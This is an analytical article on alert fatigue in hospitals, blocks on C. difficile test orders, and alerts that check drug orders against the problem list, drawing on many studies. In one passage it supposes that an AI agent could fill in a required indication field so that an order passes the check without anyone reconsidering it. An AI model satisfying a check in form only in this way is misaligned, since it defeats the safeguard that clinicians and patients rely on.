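The best-known evidence that physicians dismiss alerts out of habit comes from Singapore. In *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022) followed 1,152 physicians from the day their hospital introduced an alert about urinary catheters left in for a long time. The alert fired 66,049 times, and the physicians dismissed it 91.2% of the time. They took an average of 5.9 seconds to respond the first time they saw it, but only 2.4 seconds by the sixtieth. They dismissed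 13% of the alerts in under a second, too fast to have read the text.

The researchers also gave each physician a habit score, updated after every alert:

$$H_{t+1} = H_t + \alpha\,(a_t - H_t)$$

Here $H_t$ is the strength of the habit before the alert, $a_t$ is 1 if the physician dismisses the alert and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the habit forms. With $\alpha$ at 0.05, a physician who starts at 0 and dismisses twenty alerts in a row reaches a habit strength of 0.64. A habit strength one standard deviation higher was associated with 64–81% higher odds of dismissing the next alert.

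This is weaker evidence than the response times. The score is a running average of past dismissals, so a physician with a lasting good reason to dismiss the alert would also score high. Physicians had plenty of such reasons with the catheter alert, because it came back each time they opened the record after dismissing it. Patients who triggered the alert did so more than 30 times on average. For example, a visiting heart specialist with no say over the catheter would have been right to dismiss the alert every time.

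A doctor who dismisses an alert quickly may still have used some judgment. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026). Many said they recognized an alert by its title, color or layout and didn't need to read it. Others admitted to clicking everything away, and one compared it to whack-a-mole. For this reason, Newton and colleagues advise hospitals not to measure alert fatigue by override rates and response times alone.

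Ancker and colleagues studied primary care clinicians in and around New York City and found that acceptance of reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for every five-percentage-point rise in the share that repeated an earlier reminder about the same patient. Clinicians with more patients did not accept fewer alerts. If repeated exposure led clinicians to ignore alerts out of habit, acceptance of a new alert should start high and then fall, but the study did not find this pattern in six newly introduced reminders. The number and quality of the alerts seem to have mattered more than how long they had been in use, although six reminders are a small sample.

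A more direct test is whether clinicians treat good and bad alerts differently. The alert in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* warned that a patient's genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. It fired only 2,361 times from 2020 to 2024, and clinicians accepted between 60% and 66% of the alerts each year, with no steady decline. They accepted 567 of 1,412 alerts (40%) when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, compared with 912 of 949 (96%) when the patient had not.

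Prescribers in Alabama barely distinguished between allergy alerts. They overrode 98.9% of alerts about a drug the patient had already received, 98.8% of alerts about a drug with no record of earlier use, and even 98.5% of alerts where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. Nearly all the alerts may have been wrong, but Masud and colleagues also consider it possible that prescribers override most alerts automatically. Physicians at the hospital told them informally that they often see an alert coming and pick a meaningless reason to get past it.

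Many of the alerts were certainly poor. A warning's positive predictive value is the share of its alerts that are right, the equivalent of block precision for blocks. Masud and colleagues did not measure it, but 70% of the alerts in their study concerned a drug the patient had received before. Some of those earlier doses may have caused the original reaction, so a better guide is the 52% of alerts where the patient had received the drug after staff recorded the allergy. Only 9.7% of alerts concerned the exact drug on the allergy list, and the rest concerned related drugs.

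Wang and colleagues also cite an estimate that US clinicians dismissed 57.6 million alerts about possible drug harm in 2014, about 5.5 million of them wrongly. By this estimate, roughly nine in ten dismissals were right, but the wrong ones led to about 196,600 adverse drug events. The two explanations are therefore compatible, since most overrides reject a poor alert, and clinicians who do this all day learn to dismiss alerts before they know whether they are good.

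A soft stop may also lead clinicians to think a warning is unimportant, because they can dismiss it. One junior doctor in Australia reasoned, "if it was so important, you couldn't click x, right?" Others said they clicked through automatically when a senior doctor had told them to prescribe the drug, because the decision wasn't theirs. A clinician approving an AI-drafted order might feel the same way and click through its warnings.

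### Cutting the number of warnings

Removing repeated warnings is an obvious first step. In the New York clinics, about a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts that a typical clinician received were repeats for the same patient within a year. The Singapore hospital could have cut its catheter alerts sharply by letting a physician silence the alert for the day.

Other unnecessary alerts come from bad timing. The most overridden alert at Mayo Clinic, which fired 303,166 times in six months, warned doctors that nobody had verified the patient's home medications. It often fired because a doctor had opened that part of the record before the pharmacist had finished with it. An indication check that ran when the doctor selected a drug would have the same problem.

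The software could also make better use of the record. Masud and colleagues estimate that their hospital could drop 52–70% of its allergy alerts by taking account of drugs the patient had already tolerated. The lower figure is more cautious because it leaves out patients whose only recorded doses came before the allergy entry. Even that reduction would mean about 53,000 fewer alerts a year. The researchers did not test the change, so nobody knows whether patients would be as safe.

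Hospitals have reason to be careful about which alerts they remove, since some help patients. Bell and colleagues cite a randomized trial in Dutch intensive care in which drug interaction alerts reduced high-risk combinations and patients' time in the unit. Ranking alerts by severity is one way to keep the useful ones prominent. Khan and Schnipper cite research in which clinicians accepted more of the severe and moderate interaction alerts once they were ranked this way.

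Cleveland Clinic instead replaced its pop-up with a block, which now fires about 41 times a day. Some laboratory physicians would use blocks more sparingly. One of them, Dr. Jackups, argues in a *CAP Today* article by Rice that blocks should be extremely rare and that a hospital should try gentler measures first. The Clinic did try gentler measures first, and its block has caused little trouble, perhaps because wrongly blocking a duplicate test usually does less harm than wrongly blocking a drug.

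Before the Boston hospital switches on a new alert, it often runs the alert for a few weeks without showing it to anyone, recording when it would have fired. A hospital could do the same with a check on AI-proposed orders and have clinicians review the orders it would have halted, to estimate block precision before a false halt delayed anyone's treatment.

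## C. difficile test orders blocked when the chart does not support them

The pop-up that doctors at Cleveland Clinic dismissed was about a stool test for *C. difficile*. Other hospitals have since blocked orders for the same test when the chart does not support them. This is harder than catching duplicate orders, because the software has to assess whether the patient's condition justifies the test.

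*C. difficile* infection causes diarrhea and kills an estimated 14,000 to 20,000 people a year in the United States. But 4–15% of hospital patients carry the bacterium without being ill, according to *Diagnostic stewardship for Clostridioides difficile testing in an acute care hospital* (Berg, Ayres and colleagues, 2023). The most sensitive laboratory tests look for the bacterium's genes, so carriers test positive too. If a carrier gets diarrhea for some other reason and a doctor orders the test, the patient may get antibiotics for an infection they don't have.

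Laxatives are the most obvious other cause of diarrhea. *A mixed-methods study assessing the performance of a clinical decision support tool* (Peaper, Rathod and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that *C. difficile* causes only 10–20% of the diarrhea that starts in hospital, and that up to 44% of tested patients had taken a laxative in the previous 48 hours. US guidelines, summarized in *Clostridiodes difficile Testing Protocol* (Kalluri, Cain and colleagues, 2025), reserve the test for patients who are not taking laxatives and have had at least three unexplained loose stools in 24 hours.

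Software can check much of the evidence for a C. difficile test without reading doctors' notes. Nurses chart the time of each laxative dose, many also count stools, and the laboratory files earlier results. Doctors seldom write that a patient's diarrhea has no other cause, so the software looks for other causes in the chart. A recent laxative dose counts against the order, but a patient who took one can still have an infection.

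### The rule in five Michigan hospitals

Henry Ford Health, a five-hospital system in southeastern Michigan, switched on its block in February 2020. Shallal, Cherabuddi and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Role of diagnostic stewardship in reducing healthcare-facility–onset Clostridioides difficile infections*. They call it a hard stop, but it is a near-hard stop. It works as follows:

1. A clinician signs an order for the test. If the patient has been in the hospital for three days or less, the order goes through.
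2. Otherwise the software looks for a laxative or similar drug in the past 48 hours, a negative test in the past seven days, a positive test during the same stay, or an age under one year.
3. If it finds any of these, it blocks the order, gives the reason and names the person to contact.
4. The clinician can stop the laxative and order the test again if the diarrhea continues for another 48 hours. The clinician can also ask the medical director of infection prevention, or a deputy, to review the case and release the order.
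5. The system cancels any order after 24 hours if nobody has collected a sample.

Suppose a patient develops loose stools on the sixth day, after two doses of a laxative, and the doctor stops the laxative. Two days later, the diarrhea has either gone, so the test is unnecessary, or continued, which is a much better reason to order it. Waiting gives the doctor evidence that wasn't in the record when they first signed the order.

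The rule doesn't use stool counts, which is probably wise. Park, Cox and colleagues (2025) reviewed 144 infections that began in hospital at the University of Virginia (*Durable Impact of Computerized Clinical Decision Support for C. difficile Testing*). In 30 of them, the test was appropriate but there had been an error in the process, most often in charting stools (11 cases). A rule that required three charted stools would halt some justified orders because nobody had charted the stools.

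From October 2019, two smaller hospitals in Michigan instead required clinicians ordering the test to confirm that the patient had had three loose stools in a day without laxatives. Wang, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025), in *Three stages of laboratory stewardship in improving appropriate Clostridioides difficile testing*, estimate that this cut testing by 28% at first but also led to a rise of about 6% a month afterwards. The hospitals called this a hard stop too, but clinicians could lift it without anyone else's approval by giving the right answer.

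### Warnings about laxatives

From March 2017 to December 2018, Yale New Haven Hospital showed a pop-up warning when a clinician ordered a C. difficile test for a patient who had taken a laxative in the past 24 hours. The warning cancelled the order unless the clinician chose to keep it.

The warning fired 3,376 times, and 42.3% of the time the clinician let it cancel the order. But many then ordered the test again and kept it when the second warning appeared, often within a minute. Peaper and colleagues therefore grouped the warnings that one clinician saw about one patient within five minutes into a single episode. Clinicians went ahead with the test in 74.5% of the 2,567 episodes.

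An investigator phoned 100 clinicians just after they had overridden the warning. The most common reasons they gave were more frequent or heavier stools (48%), current antibiotic treatment, which makes the infection more likely (34%), and an instruction from the attending physician, the senior doctor in charge (28%). Some learned from the call that their patient had taken a laxative, although they had just dismissed a warning about it. The laboratory completed 56% of the tests after a call and 60% without one, a difference that could be due to chance.

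Attending physicians accepted the warning more readily than residents did. A resident following an attending's instruction may not have felt free to drop the order, and the attending may not have known about the laxative.

Clinicians at the University of Alabama at Birmingham overrode its laxative warning about 57% of the time, with no significant change over the years, Long, Fleece and colleagues (2026) report in *Long-term Utility of Clinical Nudges within Clostridioides difficile Diagnostic Stewardship*. Prescribers there override almost every allergy alert. To keep the test order, clinicians had to acknowledge that a "positive result will be of no value". Fifty clinicians, 2.5% of the total, accounted for a fifth of the warnings, so a hospital might achieve more by talking to them than by changing the warning.

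*Head-to-Head Comparison of “Soft Stop” and “Hard Stop” alerts* (Sonia, Dzieniszewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that 35 of 89 patients with positive tests at Westchester Medical Center in New York had taken laxatives in the previous 48 hours. The hospital first introduced a soft stop, a warning that clinicians could override, and for six months a physician asked everyone who overrode it to cancel the test. The hospital's standardized infection ratio (its reported infections divided by the number expected for a hospital like it) did not change. The hospital then barred the test for any patient on laxatives, and the ratio soon fell.

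The share of tests that came back positive stayed about the same over the three years, even as testing fell. If the alerts had mainly prevented tests on patients without the bacterium, that share should have risen. The hospital seems to have tested fewer carriers and perhaps fewer infected patients, as well as fewer people who would have tested negative.

### Approval by a second clinician

UNC Medical Center in North Carolina had also tried an alert, in 2020, with no effect. In May 2022 it introduced a block, and exceptions required approval from an attending physician in the antimicrobial stewardship program, which oversees antibiotic use. *Effects of a hard stop for C. difficile testing* (Doughman, Weber and colleagues, 2023) covers the first months of the block.

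Of the 85 orders that broke the hospital's testing guideline, clinicians took 53 (62%) to the stewardship program, which approved 33 and refused 20. For the other 32 (38%), clinicians got approval from someone else or from no one. For a clinician who could go ahead without approval, the block was in practice a soft stop.

An associate chief medical officer emailed the clinicians behind 18 of the 32 orders to ask why. Three had not known about the approval rule, two said the patient had refused the laxatives but the refusal was never charted, and two gave another reason specific to the patient. No single type of answer dominated. The share of orders that avoided the required review fell from 53% in the first month to 33% in the sixth, which Doughman and colleagues attribute partly to this feedback. But there were only 85 orders in about six months, or about 14 a month, so the drop amounts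 to about three orders.

The specialists approved 62% of the requests they reviewed, so by the hospital's own judgment most of those halts were false halts, and block precision among the reviewed requests was 38%. Precision across all the block's halts may have been higher, because clinicians with a weak case may have given up when they saw the block, and the 85 orders probably don't include theirs. The hospital ran 175 fewer tests than in the same months of 2021. If all 175 were orders that clinicians rightly abandoned at the block, precision would be about 86%, leaving aside the 32 orders that nobody in the program reviewed.

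UMass Memorial Medical Center in Massachusetts made approval easier to get. Rader, Philip and colleagues (2026) describe its block in an abstract that appears under an unrelated title, *Influenza Positivity in Acute Myocardial Infarction Compared With Other Emergency Department Diagnoses*. The alert window linked to a group chat with the medical directors of infection prevention. The clinician had to record who had approved the test, and staff regularly checked the logs. In just over a year, the block fired 432 times for 214 patients, and 79 tests went ahead. It ran only from 7 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays, so it didn't halt orders at night, when approval might have been slow. However, a clinician who didn't want to ask for approval could wait until the evening.

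At two UPMC hospitals in Pittsburgh, the review came after the order had taken effect. Nurses collected the sample and sent it to the laboratory, which held it until an infection prevention specialist had read the chart and, if necessary, spoken to the bedside nurse. Between January and October 2022, these specialists reviewed 3,395 orders and found that 429 did not meet the criteria. They canceled 217 of those, let 116 through because the doctor disagreed, and let 96 through because they couldn't reach the doctor.

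In Philadelphia an order stayed blocked if nobody made the phone call, but in Pittsburgh the test went ahead if nobody answered the call. Pittsburgh's rule protects patients from delay, but almost a quarter of the unsupported orders went ahead because of unanswered calls.

The table shows the results of tests that went ahead although the order had broken the rule.

| Hospitals | How the order went ahead | Tests completed | Positive |
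|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | The clinician dismissed the warning | 1,165 | About 9% |
| Henry Ford, Michigan | The medical director or a deputy approved it | 248 | 26 (10%) |
| UPMC, Pittsburgh | The doctor insisted or could not be reached | 146 | At least 20 (14%) |
| UMass Memorial | A medical director or infectious disease doctor approved it | 79 | 20 (25%) |

At Yale, tests ordered straight after a warning were about as likely to be positive as tests that triggered no warning. In Alabama they were slightly less likely to be positive (7.0% against 8.5%). Recent laxative use therefore does little to predict whether the test will be positive. It mainly makes a positive result harder to interpret, because the diarrhea has another possible cause. Campodónico, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) point out in *A diagnostic stewardship approach to prevent unnecessary testing* that the guideline's advice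 against testing these patients is weak and rests on very low-quality evidence. They argue that hospitals should allow exceptions based on clinical judgment.

Their own study, at Johns Hopkins Hospital, shows how lenient reviewers can be. Software there blocked a different stool test, for bacteria such as *Salmonella*, after a patient's third day in the hospital. Junior laboratory physicians and fellows decided on exceptions without clear criteria. They approved 105 of 129 requests, including 15 of the 23 for patients who had no diarrhea, and only two of the 105 tests were positive. The hospital then drew up criteria, the first being that the patient must have diarrhea.

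Requiring clinicians to ask for approval may reduce testing even when every request is granted. In a three-hospital study of *C. difficile* testing, clinicians who overrode a warning then needed a passcode from the laboratory. According to Shallal and colleagues, the laboratory gave one to everyone who asked. Testing still fell by 25–37%, according to the figures in *Prescriber Behavior in Clostridioides difficile Testing* (Mizusawa, Small and colleagues, 2019). Since the laboratory did not judge the orders, the fall must have come from the warning and the effort of asking.

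### When the chart is wrong

The two uncharted refusals at UNC are a different kind of false halt, in which the rule works as designed but blocks a justified order because the record is incomplete. In a typical case, a doctor prescribes a daily laxative, the patient declines it, and the nurse doesn't record the refusal. Two days later the patient has diarrhea. The software finds the laxative in the record and blocks the test, even though the patient never took the laxative and nothing else explains the diarrhea.

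Two of 18 replies is too few to estimate how often this happens. The hospital also learned of the refusals only because it emailed people who had bypassed the approval process. If those clinicians had abandoned their orders, the error would have stayed hidden, and the two tests would have been counted as needless tests prevented.

A language model checking an AI-proposed order against the same chart would make the same mistake, even if its medical reasoning were sound. The nurse and the patient know what happened, so a better block could show the clinician the dose it relied on, with its time, and offer a way to dispute it. The nurse could then correct the entry and the software could rerun the check, which would release the order and fix the record for the next check. The reviewers in Pittsburgh already did part of this by speaking to the bedside nurse when the chart left them unsure.

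Charts also go out of date quickly. The most common reason for cancellation in Pittsburgh (30% of cases) was that the patient's diarrhea had stopped by the time someone reviewed the order. Those orders may have been reasonable when the doctor placed them.

### What happened to patients without a test

The best evidence on whether canceling the test is safe comes from the UPMC hospitals. Berg and colleagues looked for *C. difficile* diagnoses in the 30 days after each of the 217 cancellations. Doctors retested in 45 cases, and seven of the tests were positive. Two of those patients were carriers, and three had recovered and then had a new bout of diarrhea. The other two had an infection that the hospital diagnosed late. One of their orders had been canceled because of laxatives and the other because of tube feeding. The delay harmed neither patient, and no patient with a canceled order needed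 intensive care or surgery, or died, because of *C. difficile*.

Two delays in 217 cancellations is about 1% (95% confidence interval roughly 0.1% to 3.3%), well below the 8% of patients whose treatment the Philadelphia block delayed. Doctors can also reorder a canceled test the next day, and the hospitals encouraged them to consider starting treatment while waiting for a result.

Other studies found little harm, but their evidence is weaker. At UNC, none of the 20 patients whose doctors were refused a test later received antibiotics for *C. difficile*. Twenty patients are too few to rule out harm: if one refusal in ten led to a missed infection, there would still be about a one-in-eight chance of seeing none in 20 patients. In Michigan, Shallal and colleagues report no readmissions due to delayed testing.

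Kalluri and colleagues followed 377 canceled orders at a Baylor hospital in Texas. Twelve patients tested positive within 30 days, and the researchers conclude that the protocol was right 96.8% of the time. But this figure counts everyone without a later positive test as uninfected, including people who had no later test. The 377 orders also include 162 for patients whose symptoms had gone and 99 for patients who gave no sample. Only 116 orders failed the testing criteria, and if all twelve positives came from that group, its positive rate would be about 10%. The charts don't record which criterion each of the twelve had failed.

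*C. the difference* (Grell, Jockel and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers at a children's hospital in Pittsburgh found 150 of 476 test orders inappropriate. The laboratory ran 46 of those 150 anyway because the doctors insisted, and none of the tests showed a true infection. This result only partly supports the reviewers' judgment, because the researchers' definition of a true infection excluded patients with another explanation for their diarrhea, such as a child on laxatives who tested positive.

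### Fewer tests also mean fewer penalties

Most of these studies compare a hospital before and after a change, so anything else that changed at the same time could explain the result. At Henry Ford, test orders fell by 28% and infections that began in hospital fell by 58% between 2018–19 and the two years from April 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic was beginning. In the two smaller Michigan hospitals, Wang and colleagues found that COVID-19 waves alone reduced testing by 21%. Henry Ford's *C. difficile* infections from outside the hospital also fell, by 16%, although the block didn't apply to tests in the first three days. Something besides the block may therefore have lowered both test orders and infections that began in hospital.

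Hospitals also tend to act when their infection rates are unusually high, as Westchester and UMass did, and such rates often fall back without intervention. The evidence that blocks reduce testing is fairly consistent. ACP's *Computerized clinical decision support may help reduce unnecessary C. diff testing* (2022) describes a two-year study of 15 US hospitals in which testing also declined. The evidence on infections is more mixed. Infections fell by 13% at the UPMC hospitals and from 0.52 to 0.41 per 1,000 patient days at UNC, but either drop could be due to chance.

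The infection figures are also hard to interpret because a hospital must report a case when a sample taken after the first few days of a stay tests positive, whether or not the doctors think the patient is infected. If the hospital tests fewer patients, it will usually report fewer infections, even if just as many people are ill.

Hospitals can lose money over these reports. The quarter of hospitals with the worst scores lose 1% of their Medicare payments, according to CMS's *Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program*. *C. difficile* makes up 16.7% of the score, according to *A business case for diagnostic stewardship* (Turbett, Daragiati and colleagues, 2026). The penalty is unchanged for fiscal year 2027 (CMS, *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System*, 2026).

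The two smaller Michigan hospitals acted after executives learned of possible penalties. Specialists reviewed only tests ordered after the third day, the ones that could count against the hospital. Staff also asked nurses to collect samples before the deadline, so that a patient who had arrived with the infection wouldn't count as having caught it there. In March 2022 the hospitals added a second laboratory test that detects the bacterium's toxin, and a case now counted only if both tests were positive. For the same patients over the following nine months, the rate was 1.40 cases per 10,000 patient days by the old test alone and 0.20 by the new method.

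Skipping the test lowers the hospital's reported infection rate whether the patient is infected or only a carrier. Skipping it spares a carrier needless antibiotics, but a missed diagnosis harms an infected patient. A hospital therefore shouldn't judge its rules for halting orders by its infection rate alone.

Antibiotic use is a better guide to whether patients benefit. At both UPMC hospitals, use of oral vancomycin, a standard treatment for *C. difficile*, fell by about 23%, although other efforts to reduce antibiotic use may have contributed. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention is developing a measure that counts only infections treated with antibiotics, according to its *Spring 2026 Vendor Webinar* (2026). The measure would exclude carriers whom doctors rightly leave untreated, but also infected patients whom nobody tests or treats.

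## Medication orders checked against the problem list in New York and Chicago

Two large US health systems have checked charts for evidence supporting a drug order, whereas the *C. difficile* rules search for evidence against an order. When a clinician selected certain drugs, software searched the patient's problem list for a diagnosis that the drug treats and, if it found none, prompted the clinician for one. People wrote all of these orders, but a hospital could run much the same check on AI-proposed orders.

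Researchers at Northwestern University ran the project from 2016 to 2022 with a grant from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. The alerts had two purposes, according to project leader Bruce Lambert in *Preventing Wrong-Drug and Wrong-Patient Errors with Indication Alerts in CPOE Systems* (CPOE is computerized order entry). They would prompt clinicians to fill gaps in the problem list, and they might make them notice that they had picked the wrong drug or opened the wrong patient's chart.

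### From the drug to the diagnosis

The check relies on a table that links each drug to the conditions it treats. Pharmacists and physicians on the team wrote it by hand. For each drug, the table lists the diagnoses that prevent an alert and those that the alert offers. For some drugs, it also accounts for the patient's age or sex. The team chose drugs with only a few well-defined uses. NewYork-Presbyterian, a hospital system in New York City, built alerts for 88 drugs, and Northwestern Medicine, in and around Chicago, built them for 206.

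Suppose a doctor in New York selects metformin, a diabetes drug, for a patient whose problem list mentions only high blood pressure. The software finds no diabetes code, so it adds a required field to the order form. Clicking the field opens a list of diagnoses. If the doctor picks type 2 diabetes, the software adds it to the problem list when the doctor signs the order. If none fits, the doctor can click "not applicable" and type a reason. The doctor can't complete the order with the field empty, but any of these answers is enough, and the software doesn't assess the order itself.

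Northwestern used a pop-up that interrupted the doctor, and limited its use to reduce the nuisance. Only attending physicians saw it, and it did not appear for refills or for any drug that the patient's record showed a clinician had prescribed before. Northwestern also switched it off in emergency departments and urgent care after users complained during a ten-day pilot. Neither system applied the check to order sets, which are ready-made bundles of orders for a common situation. New York's alerts covered only hospital inpatients, while Northwestern's also covered outpatients.

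In the project's early data, clinicians added a diagnosis after 83% of the alerts in New York and 47% of those at Northwestern. The required field probably accounts for some of the difference, but the two systems also had different patients and drugs.

### Before and after the alerts

The study was an interrupted time series, which means that the researchers measured the same rates every week before and after the change and looked for a break. They used 33 weeks before the alerts and 65 weeks after, and fitted this model to each outcome:

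$$y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 A_t + \beta_3 s_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the rate in week $t$, $A_t$ is 0 before the alerts began and 1 afterwards, and $s_t$ is the number of weeks since they began. $\beta_1$ is the trend before the alerts, $\beta_2$ is the jump when they began, and $\beta_3$ is the change in the trend afterwards.

Besides added diagnoses, the researchers counted two kinds of possible mistake. In both, a clinician abandoned an order before signing it and placed another within ten minutes, either for the same drug for a different patient or for a drug with a similar name for the same patient. They also counted retractions, in which the clinician signed the first order and then canceled it.

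| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses added | 19,873 | 65,325 |
| Order abandoned, same drug ordered for another patient | 156 | 276 |
| Order abandoned, similar-sounding drug ordered for the same patient | 280 | 373 |
| Order retracted, same drug ordered for another patient | No significant change | No significant change |

The figures are rates per 100,000 orders that a clinician started for a study drug when the patient's problem list had no matching diagnosis.

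The alerts clearly led clinicians to add diagnoses, since the rate more than tripled and nearly all of the modeled rise came when the alerts began. Their effect on abandoned orders is much less certain. The estimated jump was 78 per 100,000 for possible wrong-patient orders (95% confidence interval about 2 to 154) and 107 per 100,000 for possible wrong-drug orders (about 17 to 197). The study had no control group, so something else that changed at the same time could have produced effects of this size.

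Lambert also reports that wrong-drug retractions slowly declined after the alerts began. Judging by the model, they mostly stopped rising. They had been increasing by about 0.18 per 100,000 orders each week, and the trend changed by −0.21, leaving it nearly flat. If the alerts had caught mistakes that clinicians would otherwise have signed and then canceled, both kinds of retraction should have fallen at once, as the researchers expected.

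The period before the alerts was also hard to measure. The team had to write software that worked out from stored data when an alert would have fired, and they used it for both periods to make the comparison fair. At Northwestern, a quarter of the alerts that this software predicted never appeared on anyone's screen. The abandonment figures leave out one of the three New York hospitals because the software that logged started orders malfunctioned there.

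### Whether an abandoned order was a mistake

AHRQ PSNet's *Indication alerts to improve problem list documentation* (2022), a federal summary of the project's early results, notes that clinicians abandoned 9.6–11.1% of the orders and says this needs further study. In later figures, clinicians left about 10.2% of their orders for the study drugs unsigned before the alerts began and 10.5% afterwards, which suggests that most of the abandoned orders had nothing to do with the alerts.

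Abandoning one order and quickly placing another is a better sign of a mistake, but it is only a proxy. A doctor might stop at the alert, decide that the patient doesn't need the drug, and then order it for the next patient. This leaves the same trace as opening the wrong chart. According to Lambert, about 25% of abandoned wrong-patient orders are confirmed errors, compared with roughly 80% of retracted ones. The project did not establish the share for wrong-drug orders.

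An earlier study of similar alerts at the University of Illinois hospital in Chicago gives a rough idea of the wrong-drug figure. Galanter, Bryson and colleagues (2014), in *Indication Alerts Intercept Drug Name Confusion Errors during Computerized Entry*, examined 127,458 alerts from 2006 to 2012. In 731 cases, a clinician abandoned the order and, within five minutes, ordered a similar-sounding drug for the same patient. Two clinicians then read each chart and counted a case as an error only if neither found a plausible reason for the first drug. They confirmed 176 cases, or 24%. In 100 of these, the mix-up was between fluticasone and its nasal form, but others were more alarming, such as metoprolol, a heart drug, ordered instead of metoclopramide, which treats nausea.

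If a quarter of the extra wrong-patient cases in the later project were real errors, the alerts caught about 30 more errors per 100,000 orders, or one in 3,300. This is close to the one in 4,000 that Galanter and colleagues give for the Chicago alerts. A wrong-patient order can kill, so catching one error in 3,300 orders may be worth the extra clicks, particularly as the alerts also improve the problem list.

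Lambert thinks the alerts work by making prescribers consider the patient, the drug and the condition together as they place the order, but has no direct evidence of what prescribers were thinking. If this explanation is right, the benefit depends on a person answering the alert's question. An AI agent that filled in the required field would meet the software's requirement without anyone reconsidering the order.

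### What a missing diagnosis usually means

Usually the order was sound and the problem list was incomplete. Clinicians checked samples of the added diagnoses against the charts and judged 88% accurate in New York and 90% at Northwestern. For every 100,000 orders without a matching diagnosis, then, prescribers added a correct diagnosis about 58,000 times. They abandoned and replaced 649 orders in a way that might indicate a mistake.

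If a hospital had halted all 100,000 orders until someone in authority released them, then for each possible mix-up it would have delayed about 90 orders for patients who had a condition the drug treats. If only a quarter of the possible mix-ups were real, it would have delayed about 360 such orders for each real one.

The reviewers checked whether the patient had the condition, not whether the patient needed the drug, so this isn't a measure of block precision. The count of mistakes includes only those that clinicians noticed themselves, so it may leave out orders they signed without a good reason.

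An order can also be wrong even when it matches a diagnosis on the problem list. Galanter and colleagues describe a patient with a history of hypertension who is admitted with sepsis and low blood pressure. A new drug to lower blood pressure would be dangerous, but the check would let the order through because hypertension is on the problem list. To catch the error, the software would also have to read the patient's current vital signs.

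The number of halts would depend heavily on the exclusions. At one New York hospital, the researchers' software estimated that, before the alerts began, 59% of started orders for the study drugs had no matching diagnosis. The software overcounted alerts there by about half in the later period, so the true figure may have been closer to 39%. At Northwestern the estimate was 6%, apparently in large part because the pop-up ignored any drug the patient had been prescribed before. That exclusion removes many pointless questions, but an old prescription is weak evidence that the patient still needs the drug.

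### Why problem lists are incomplete

*Healthcare provider attitudes towards the problem list in an electronic health record* describes three common faults of problem lists: clinicians disagree about what belongs on them, some major conditions are never added, and minor or inactive ones accumulate. Missing conditions cause false halts, and outdated ones can let bad orders through. For example, sinusitis left on the list from last winter will support a mistaken order for amoxicillin this week.

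Asking clinicians to complete the problem list outside the ordering process has been less successful. *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention* tested software that inferred 12 heart, lung and blood diseases from data elsewhere in the record and suggested adding them to the list. At four health systems, clinicians added the disease in 63,777 of 288,832 opportunities (22.1%). That was 4.6 times as many additions as in the control group, but standard measures of care quality did not improve.

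The researchers had expected clinicians to accept more of the suggestions, because early testing had shown that most were right. According to EHRIntelligence, the researchers thought clinicians may not have read the alerts, may have considered the list someone else's job, or may have had too many other alerts. *Automated Diagnosis Alerts to Enhance Problem List Completeness* (Shrestha, Del Vecchio and colleagues, 2025) reports an even smaller share accepted at two Ochsner hospitals in 2025, where clinicians accepted 9.87% of 20,577 alerts for missing diagnoses.

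The New York and Chicago alerts may have done better because the clinician had just chosen a drug and usually knew what it was for. The comparison is loose because the diseases and alert designs differed, but it supports asking for a missing indication while the clinician is placing the order.

Software could also look for the indication elsewhere before asking anyone, for instance by having a language model search the free-text notes.

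### Drugs with many uses

The alerts worked well partly because the team avoided drugs with many uses. Walton, Galanter and colleagues tested a similar alert in *A trial of inpatient indication based prescribing during computerized order entry*, using three drugs that doctors often prescribe off-label (for a purpose the US Food and Drug Administration has not approved). The drugs were lansoprazole, which reduces stomach acid; immune globulin, a preparation of antibodies; and Factor VIIa, which helps blood clot.

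The first screen offered approved indications, plus one off-label use for Factor VIIa. Clinicians who rejected these saw a second screen, where they could choose an off-label indication, enter free text or give no answer. Two reviewers then determined the actual indication from the chart, and a third settled disagreements.

| Drug | Alerts | Clinician's answer matched the chart | Off-label by chart review |
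|---|---|---|---|
| Lansoprazole | 873 | 63% | 87% |
| Immune globulin | 55 | 49% | 100% |
| Factor VIIa | 25 | 29% | 100% |

Off-label prescribing is legal and can rest on good evidence, so a check that accepted only approved uses would halt some sound orders. But by the researchers' criteria, 77% of the lansoprazole orders and all of the Factor VIIa orders lacked good evidence. Doctors often gave lansoprazole to prevent stress ulcers in patients at low risk, for example. A hospital might reasonably want someone to question such orders, but the clinician would often not give the real reason.

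Experts disagree about what counts as off-label. In *Polypharmacy in Pediatric Palliative Care*, clinicians and pharmacists reviewed the same 951 drug treatments for seriously ill children. The clinicians classed 18.4% as off-label and the pharmacists 32.9%. Much of the gap concerned doses rather than indications, but the designers of a check based on drug labels would still have to choose between the two classifications.

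One alternative is to build the table from what doctors prescribe. MedGuard, a commercial system in Taiwan, learned which drugs go with which diagnoses from 1.3 billion prescriptions. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) covers a year of its use in a hospital's outpatient clinics. MedGuard flagged 2.28% of 438,558 prescriptions, and doctors accepted a suggested diagnosis or made another correction in 56.55% of those cases. The study had no control group, and some of its authors work for the company that makes MedGuard.

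Acceptance ranged from 97% in ophthalmology, where most drugs have an obvious purpose, to none in rheumatology and surgery. Rheumatologists prescribe omeprazole to protect the stomach from steroids, but MedGuard suggested reflux or ulcers. Surgeons prescribed colchicine for inflammation after an operation, but MedGuard suggested gout. It also associated quetiapine mainly with conditions that call for high doses, such as schizophrenia, although psychiatrists use low doses for insomnia and anxiety.

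These doctors rejected the wrong suggestions, but a hurried doctor could accept them and record schizophrenia for a patient with insomnia. Another weakness of a table learned from prescriptions is that it counts common practice as justification. If most doctors in the data prescribed antibiotics for colds, the table would list colds as an indication for antibiotics.

### Convenient answers

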